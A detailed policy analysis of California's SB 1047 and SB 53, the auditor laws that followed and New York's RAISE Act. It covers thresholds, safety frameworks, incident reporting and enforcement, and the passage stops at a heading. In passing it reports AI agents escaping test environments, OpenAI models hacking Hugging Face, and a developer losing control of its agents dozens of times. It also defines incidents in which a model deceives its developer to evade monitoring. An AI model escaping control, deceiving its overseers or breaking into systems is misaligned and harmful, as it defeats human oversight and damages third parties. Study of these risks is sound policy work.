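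For this reason, another assurance in Wiener's letter, that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", needs more caution than his denial of licensing. The clause on refraining from training was still in the bill the following month, and on a plain reading it would have made some training runs unlawful. He had a possible defense, because the Assembly committee noted of the matching clause on release that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best not to go ahead.

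The bill came closest to requiring permission in June 2024, though at a later stage than training. Under the committee's amendments, starting in 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. A new state body would have accredited the auditors. If the auditor never replied, the developer could not have used the model. This is permission as the earlier table defines it, although a private firm would have granted it. The final text instead required yearly audits and let a developer use and release a model without waiting for an audit.

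### Who changed the bill

The first important changes concerned which models the bill covered. In his May 2024 letter, Wiener said he had met with startup founders, academics and open-source developers, some of whom feared that the duties would fall on them. He said he was considering changing the definition of a covered model. By early June the bill had a $100 million cost floor, which exempted anyone without a very large budget. The final text also lacked the February clause on models of similar capability, so an unusually efficient developer could have built an equally powerful model that the bill didn't cover.

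The Assembly committee made the biggest changes to the duties before training. By then the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", for which a developer needed "reasonable assurance" that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. The Chamber argued that developers have to train a model to find out what it can do, so requiring this assurance before training would prevent them from training frontier models at all.

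The last step of that argument was wrong, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model by following the bill's other rules. But the Chamber was right that the bill required a finding about a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. It also reasoned that if very large models are inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them from the bill. With the exemption gone, the bill would have required every developer of a covered model to have a safety protocol.

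The same amendments replaced the clause on refraining from training with a general duty to take other reasonable measures against risk. That clause was the only one in any of these versions that expressly told developers not to start training. Its removal drew little discussion, and the committee's analysis gives no separate reason for it. The committee was much more explicit about release, where it replaced "refrain" with a flat prohibition.

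Wiener accepted another round of amendments on 15 August. Pluribus News reported that the changes drew on feedback from AI experts, including the developer Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the amendments removed the perjury penalty, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped the plan for a Frontier Model Division. The newspaper added that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

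Of the three changes, the new legal standard probably mattered most to developers. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", concerned the result, so a developer had to be able to give grounds for confidence that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. A company that took every sensible precaution but still could not say how its model would behave might meet the new standard but not the old one. Wiener had pointed out in May that California law already required everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause injury or damage, so by September the bill's standard of care was largely familiar. Its main additions were the steps a developer had to complete before training and the documents it had to disclose.

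Y Combinator, a startup funder, had promoted the idea that the perjury penalty could send software developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. Brookings explained that this was unlikely because perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false. An honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have qualified. Removing the penalty reduced the personal risk to executives who lied to the state and probably changed little for other executives.

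Legislators also narrowed the fines. The February version would have let a court fine a developer up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation of any kind, and up to 30% for later ones. The final version kept the percentages but applied them to the cost of computing power, and only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a training run with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A company that started the same run without a safety protocol, and caused no such harm or threat, might have faced an injunction but not this fine.

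These concessions won over some critics. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. Others still wanted the bill stopped. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology. On the day of the August amendments, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they would support a veto if the bill passed the Assembly in its current form. The Senate nevertheless approved the final text 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

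### The veto message and the replies

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

The bill contained a partial answer, since the Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency could not have touched the $100 million floor. The Assembly committee had seen the difficulty in June: if the price of computing fell and models below the floor turned out to be dangerous, the Legislature would have to pass another law. Newsom's objection therefore had force against the final text. It had less against the February version, which covered models of similar capability whatever they cost. The concession to startups had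 opened part of the gap that the governor complained about. (Whether compute is a sound basis for regulation at all is a wider dispute, which a later section takes up.)

His second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Regulating AI by its use suits many harms, since a hiring program can discriminate whatever its size and a model that summarizes recipes needs little oversight.

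Judging risk by a model's use fits the harms in SB 1047 less well. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might do so through the same general chat service that summarizes recipes, so its ordinary use would reveal little about the danger. Wiener had defended the bill in May as a response to a few concrete catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee thought the duties were not onerous because they broadly matched tests that developers already claimed to carry out. Still, Newsom was correct on the narrower point that a developer would have had to comply even if it built a very large model for a harmless purpose.

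Newsom's third complaint was about evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by California agencies.

Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and that he would have welcomed the governor's input while it could still be changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. Expert support is not the same as data, however, so Wiener and Newsom were partly talking past each other. The Assembly committee estimated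 in June that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the compute that would trigger the bill, so nobody could have tested the models it was meant for. Newsom took the lack of evidence as a reason to study the matter further, while supporters thought it justified having precautions ready. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

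Newsom also warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto on the same ground, saying the bill would have stifled AI innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener replied that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He said the veto left them with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry, though Newsom's message cannot show how much that influence affected his decision.

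Wiener's broadest charge was that Newsom contradicted himself by complaining that the bill did both too little and too much. The two complaints can be reconciled, because Newsom wanted the law to follow a system's actual risk, which would cover some small models and exempt some large ones. But he did not explain how a developer or an official could measure that risk before a model was trained. SB 1047 had used cost and compute because a developer can know both at that stage.

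In his veto message, Newsom also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that "[s]afety protocols must be adopted", that the state needed proactive guardrails with enforceable consequences, and that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

He made no mention of permission, licensing or approval. He accurately described the bill as requiring developers to put safeguards and policies in place, and he said the Board of Frontier Models would "oversee the development" of large models, but he did not claim that it could block one. None of his stated arguments depended on whether developers needed a safety protocol before training or only before release, and the first would favor covering more models. The veto is therefore poor evidence that California considered and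 rejected requiring permission before training, because the bill contained no such requirement and its author had rejected a license even for release.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He convened a working group, and Wiener turned its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53.

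## California's SB 53: publish a plan and report incidents

On 17 June 2025, the working group delivered its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues proposed a "trust but verify" approach to frontier models. Their recommendations emphasized evidence-based policymaking, transparency, reports of harmful events, and thresholds that adapt to the technology, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

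*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to the resulting law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, explains the idea. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers gain evidence that should help them write later rules.

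SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, put this approach into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In response to the calls for transparency and for reports of harmful events, it requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents to the state. On thresholds, it requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

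The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed even this lighter law. It objected that companies would spend significant time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Newsom said the law struck the right balance by working with the companies without "submitting to industry".

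### Which developers the law covers

The full text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

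A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has "initiated the training" of one. The definition counts the compute the developer intends to use, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

This revenue test replaced SB 1047's test of what a model cost to train. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report serious incidents. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most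 capable in the world.

SB 53's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the law sets no fine for it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law will apply to it. The Legislature would have to pass any changes.

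### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. This document describes how the company manages "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

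- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects a model's parameters from theft. Other required topics are how the company reviews these precautions when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

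For each topic, the law requires the company to describe its own approach but sets no minimum standard. For example, a company must explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not specify how often it must hire them or what they must test. No official has to approve the framework.

### How binding a company's own promises are

A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get an outside test before releasing any model that could help with biological weapons. Releasing such a model without that test would violate California law, even though California never required the test itself.

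The company must review its framework at least once a year and may also revise it at any other time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, and it gives the state no power to reject the justification.

If the company in the example decided on 1 March to drop the outside test, it would have to publish the revised framework by 31 March. Once it had published the revision, it could release such models without the test. SB 53 does not specify which version binds a company during the 30 days, so it is less clear whether the company could rely on the new version on 10 March, before publishing it. Waiting would be safer, because the law separately forbids a large developer to mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework, and the old promise would still be on the company's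 website.

The framework therefore works best against a company that breaks a promise without admitting it. A company that openly abandons a promise has to explain the change to the public, its customers and its staff, but it does not need the state's approval. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

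### What the state learns, and when

| Event | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run begins | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| A developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | A transparency report | The public | Before release or at the same time |
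| A developer discovers a critical safety incident | An incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A disclosure of the incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it plans to train a model or has begun training one. A new developer might reveal this by publishing its first framework, since the duty to have one can apply from the first day of training. But the law sets no deadline for that first framework. An established developer's framework already covers its frontier models in general, so the developer need not produce a new document for its next training run.

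This gives California less advance notice than the European Commission, which should hear about a model within two weeks of the developer learning that it will pass the EU's lower threshold. If a company starts training a model in March, trains it for four months and tests it for two more, California might not learn of it until the company publishes its transparency report in September.

It is open to dispute whether the EU Act applies to a model used only inside the company that developed it. California's SB 53 covers internal use explicitly, requiring large developers to send summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of that use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The office could learn from a summary that a company was relying on an unreleased model, but the law does not require the summary to name the model or state its training compute, and the summary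 may arrive after months of use. The office must limit access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

The transparency report published at release must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and give the public a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. A company may include all of this in the "system card" or "model card" that developers often publish with a new model, and it can post the report at the same time as it releases the model.

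A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the full text of a safety protocol. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General must use the office's general investigative powers to see what a company has removed.

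### Which incidents count

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

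The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law's threshold for reportable incidents as high and said that advocates of stricter regulation wanted to lower it after models broke out of their test environments that summer. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and did $50 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

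SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so an incident early in a training run might involve a model that does not yet meet the definition. The law encourages developers to report incidents with other general-purpose models but does not require it.

The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline. Members of the public can also file reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the governor that does not name companies. Until then, it does not have to tell the public how many reports it has received.

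### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 depends heavily on what companies disclose, so their employees are an important check. The law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but not proof.

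If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

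The protection does not cover everyone who might notice a problem. An engineer who works on a model's speed and sees a safety test falsified may fall outside the definition, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU Act's maximum is at least 3%. A company that committed many violations could owe much more, but a single fine is unlikely to change a decision about a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

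The Attorney General can sue over a framework breach, but SB 53 gives no official the power to delay a training run, order changes to a model or withdraw it from the market. Under the law, a developer that publishes its documents, follows its framework and reports its incidents may train and release any model.

### The first year in force

In February 2026, when the law was barely a month old, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By late November there was still little direct evidence of its effectiveness. No total for incident reports was public, and no suit seeking fines under SB 53 was known. The major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the Legislature noted in the law, so its first effect on them was to make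 existing promises enforceable.

The strongest pressure on the law came from the security incidents of summer 2026. In August, after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and had misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 prohibits very similar conduct if the policies belong to a company's framework or the statements concern catastrophic risk. But the suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on older and more general law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'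 Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum.

The older laws likely appeal in part because they allow more than a fine. Bonta is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If he wins, a judge could restrict how the company trains and tests models, which no state official can do under SB 53.

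The suit also suggests how much the state had not known. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. These incidents may not all have been cyberattacks or reportable under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

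Advocacy groups also went to court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They too relied on unfair competition law. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's fines.

### Does anyone verify?

Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They want California to build a stronger system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Two of the contributors, lead writer Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the 2025 report that led to the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor has joined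 the Office of Emergency Services.

Their description of SB 53 as an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" overstates what the law does. The law requires companies to make claims and punishes large developers for false ones, but it does not give the state access to a model or require anyone outside the company to test it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

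In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation argues that the same restraint is a strength because disclosure leaves companies room to experiment, while requiring approval before release would base rules on hypothetical harms. It adds that lawmakers first need the information the law will produce, because experts have not agreed on standards for dangerous behavior. This defense depends on the information being complete enough to learn from, and the law's definition of an incident leaves out many of the events lawmakers would most want to study.

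### Outside auditors: SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to address the lack of verification. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Bauer-Kahan said the state could not let the industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

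Despite that headline, the two laws seem mainly to organize the supply of auditors, and they do not appear to oblige a frontier developer to hire one before it trains or releases a model. Newsom's executive order of 18 September supports this reading, because in it he asked state agencies how California could *require* independent verification of the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53. He also told agencies to speed up work on both new laws.

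Registration alone may not make an auditor independent. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. CalMatters, which quoted him in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reported that the governor's experts wanted California to license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies.

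### What the state now wants to add

Those proposals come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared in response to the September order and Newsom released on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would count. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state would learn something about work inside the companies from this disclosure, but not when a particular training run had begun.

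The report also proposes a suspension power, which California lacks. Officials could order a halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. As UA.News explains in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A separate power would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which could limit how companies build models as well as how they release them.

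Testing during training would amount to a permission requirement only if a developer had to wait for a satisfactory result before continuing, and the governor's summary of the recommendations doesn't include that condition. The recommendations bind no one unless the Legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

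## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its final text repeats the wording of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed a quite different version on 19 December 2025. It forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this ban. Illinois has since enacted a similar law with one addition, a yearly outside audit, which New York's legislators had considered and dropped.

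### Signing a bill on a promise

A New York governor cannot rewrite a bill that the Legislature has passed. A governor who wants changes can veto the bill, or agree on the changes with legislative leaders, sign the bill as it stands, and rely on the Legislature to pass the changes in its next session. The law that makes these changes is called a "chapter amendment" because each new statute becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Until the amendment passes, the original text is the law.

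The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Six months later, Governor Hochul signed the same text on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

Governor Hochul's announcement described the deal she had reached with legislators, which differed from the bill she signed. The release, published by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentioned a new office in the Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The signed bill created no such office and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

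Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, but Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March. On a literal count, the original law, including its ban, may have been in force for about a week, though nobody is known to have relied on it.

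### What the ban prohibited

The ban in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training compute. "Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

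"Deploy" covered the developer's own use of a model as well as its release, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used a new model on its own customer records would have had to meet the same standard as a company that sold access to one. Because training was exempt, the ban would not have stopped anyone from building a model. Newsom had vetoed a very similar prohibition in SB 1047 about fifteen months earlier.

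The developer was the first to decide whether the ban applied to its model. Suppose a company finished testing a model on 1 March and concluded that the remaining risk was reasonable. Before deploying it, the company had to have a written safety protocol, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could then deploy the model on 2 March without hearing from either. If the Attorney General thought the company had misjudged the risk, the remedy was to sue, and a judge could fine the company or order it to stop.

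Under a permit system, the company would have had to persuade an official before it deployed the model, whereas under the RAISE Act the Attorney General had to persuade a judge afterward. The Attorney General could have sued before anyone was hurt, because the clause concerned the risk and did not require actual harm. But the state would first have had to learn that the model was in use and gather evidence about what it could do, which might have taken a long time if the model was used only inside the company.

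The clause was still demanding for developers. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, listed it under "strict liability", which means liability for a result regardless of how careful someone was. The label is partly right, because a company that tested a model thoroughly and missed a danger could have broken the law in good faith. But a court would probably have considered the company's precautions when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable", so liability would have depended partly on care.

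The clause was harder to apply to misuse by other people. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the terrorist's act was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Few individual acts of terrorism are a probable consequence of releasing a chat service, so a developer could have argued that the clause hardly ever applied to misuse, even though weapons were one of the two dangers it named.

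The amendment also deleted a less prominent duty to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk before deploying a model. Together, the two deleted clauses had set a limit on risk that did not depend on what a company had promised. Under the amended law, a developer must write a framework and follow it, but decides for itself how much risk the framework allows.

### What legislators had already removed

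The bill had lost several other duties, including the audit and the whistleblower protections, before the Legislature passed it on 12 June. Both were in the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, and in an amended print from early June. Cooley attributes their loss to the 2026 amendment, but neither was in the text that Hochul signed.

| | First print, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
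|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on training compute | The same | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Filing before training | A safety protocol, from newcomers only | None | A statement about the company, if it trains in New York |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
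| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | No provision |

New York came closest to regulating a particular training run with its filing for newcomers, which applied to any company about to train a model large enough to make it a large developer. Before training, the company would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it and send a copy to the Attorney General. The protocol could omit the parts on testing, presumably because there was nothing yet to test. Nobody had to approve the protocol, so this was a notification rule. It did not apply to the established laboratories that were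 likely to train the largest models.

Dropping the audit also weakened the ban on deploying models that were too dangerous. The auditor would have checked compliance with the whole section of the law containing the ban, and so would have had to consider whether the company had violated it. The Attorney General could have read the full report on request. Without an audit, the state would have had to find a violation by itself.

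### The governor's redraft and the industry

Hochul's main reason, given in a memorandum that accompanied her signature, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). As another reason, she said in her announcement that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

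Both reasons could explain why the ban disappeared. The law did not define "unreasonable", and SB 53 has no equivalent clause. But American courts routinely decide whether a risk was unreasonable, usually in negligence cases, and legislators who wanted more precision could have listed required tests or safeguards. They removed the standard instead. The amended law is more specific about documents but contains no standard for when a model is too dangerous to use.

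The industry had lobbied against the bill. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wrote to Hochul about it in June 2025, and Kiowa County Press reported that technology companies and industry groups opposed both New York's bill and California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, said at the signing that they had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws. None of this shows that a particular company asked for the ban's removal, or that Hochul would have kept the ban without the pressure.

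Bores, who had an interest in presenting the compromise as a victory, called the result the strongest AI transparency law in the country. The amendment did add transparency measures that the original law lacked: a report for each new model, summaries of the risks of internal use and a dedicated office. It also widened the definition of the harms that developers must consider. It lowered the threshold from 100 victims to more than 50 and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, removed the "probable consequence" test that had made misuse hard to cover.

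### The law that starts in January 2027

A large developer that already complies with SB 53 will need little new documentation for New York's RAISE Act. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

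The most noticeable difference from California's law is the deadline for reporting incidents. The amendment, as the New York State Senate published it, gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that reaches that point at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, whereas California would give it until 19 January.

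New York will receive incident reports sooner, but they will cover fewer kinds of incident than the original law required. That law would have required developers to report the theft of a model's parameters or a critical failure of their controls if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment adopted California's list, under which a theft of parameters must be reported only if it results in death or injury.

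Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months by default, as in California, but in New York a developer needs the office's agreement to change the schedule. This gives the state some control over how often it receives information about unreleased models, though it does not get access to the models themselves.

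These reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has supervised their cybersecurity for years. DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, whose appointment Hochul announced in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research center at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

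DIGIT has broad power to write regulations implementing the law, a power SB 53 does not give the California agency in charge. The amendment lets DIGIT consider further "reporting or publication requirements", such as making developers send it their frameworks. It could perhaps use this power to require notice of each large training run. A regulation that let it veto a run would be much harder to defend in court, because the statute mentions reports and publications but not approvals.

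New York's Attorney General can sue a large developer for fines on the same grounds as in California, including failure to send a required document. The amended law no longer mentions court orders to stop a violation. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might still seek an order under one of those, as California's Attorney General did against OpenAI. On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

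### The registration rule

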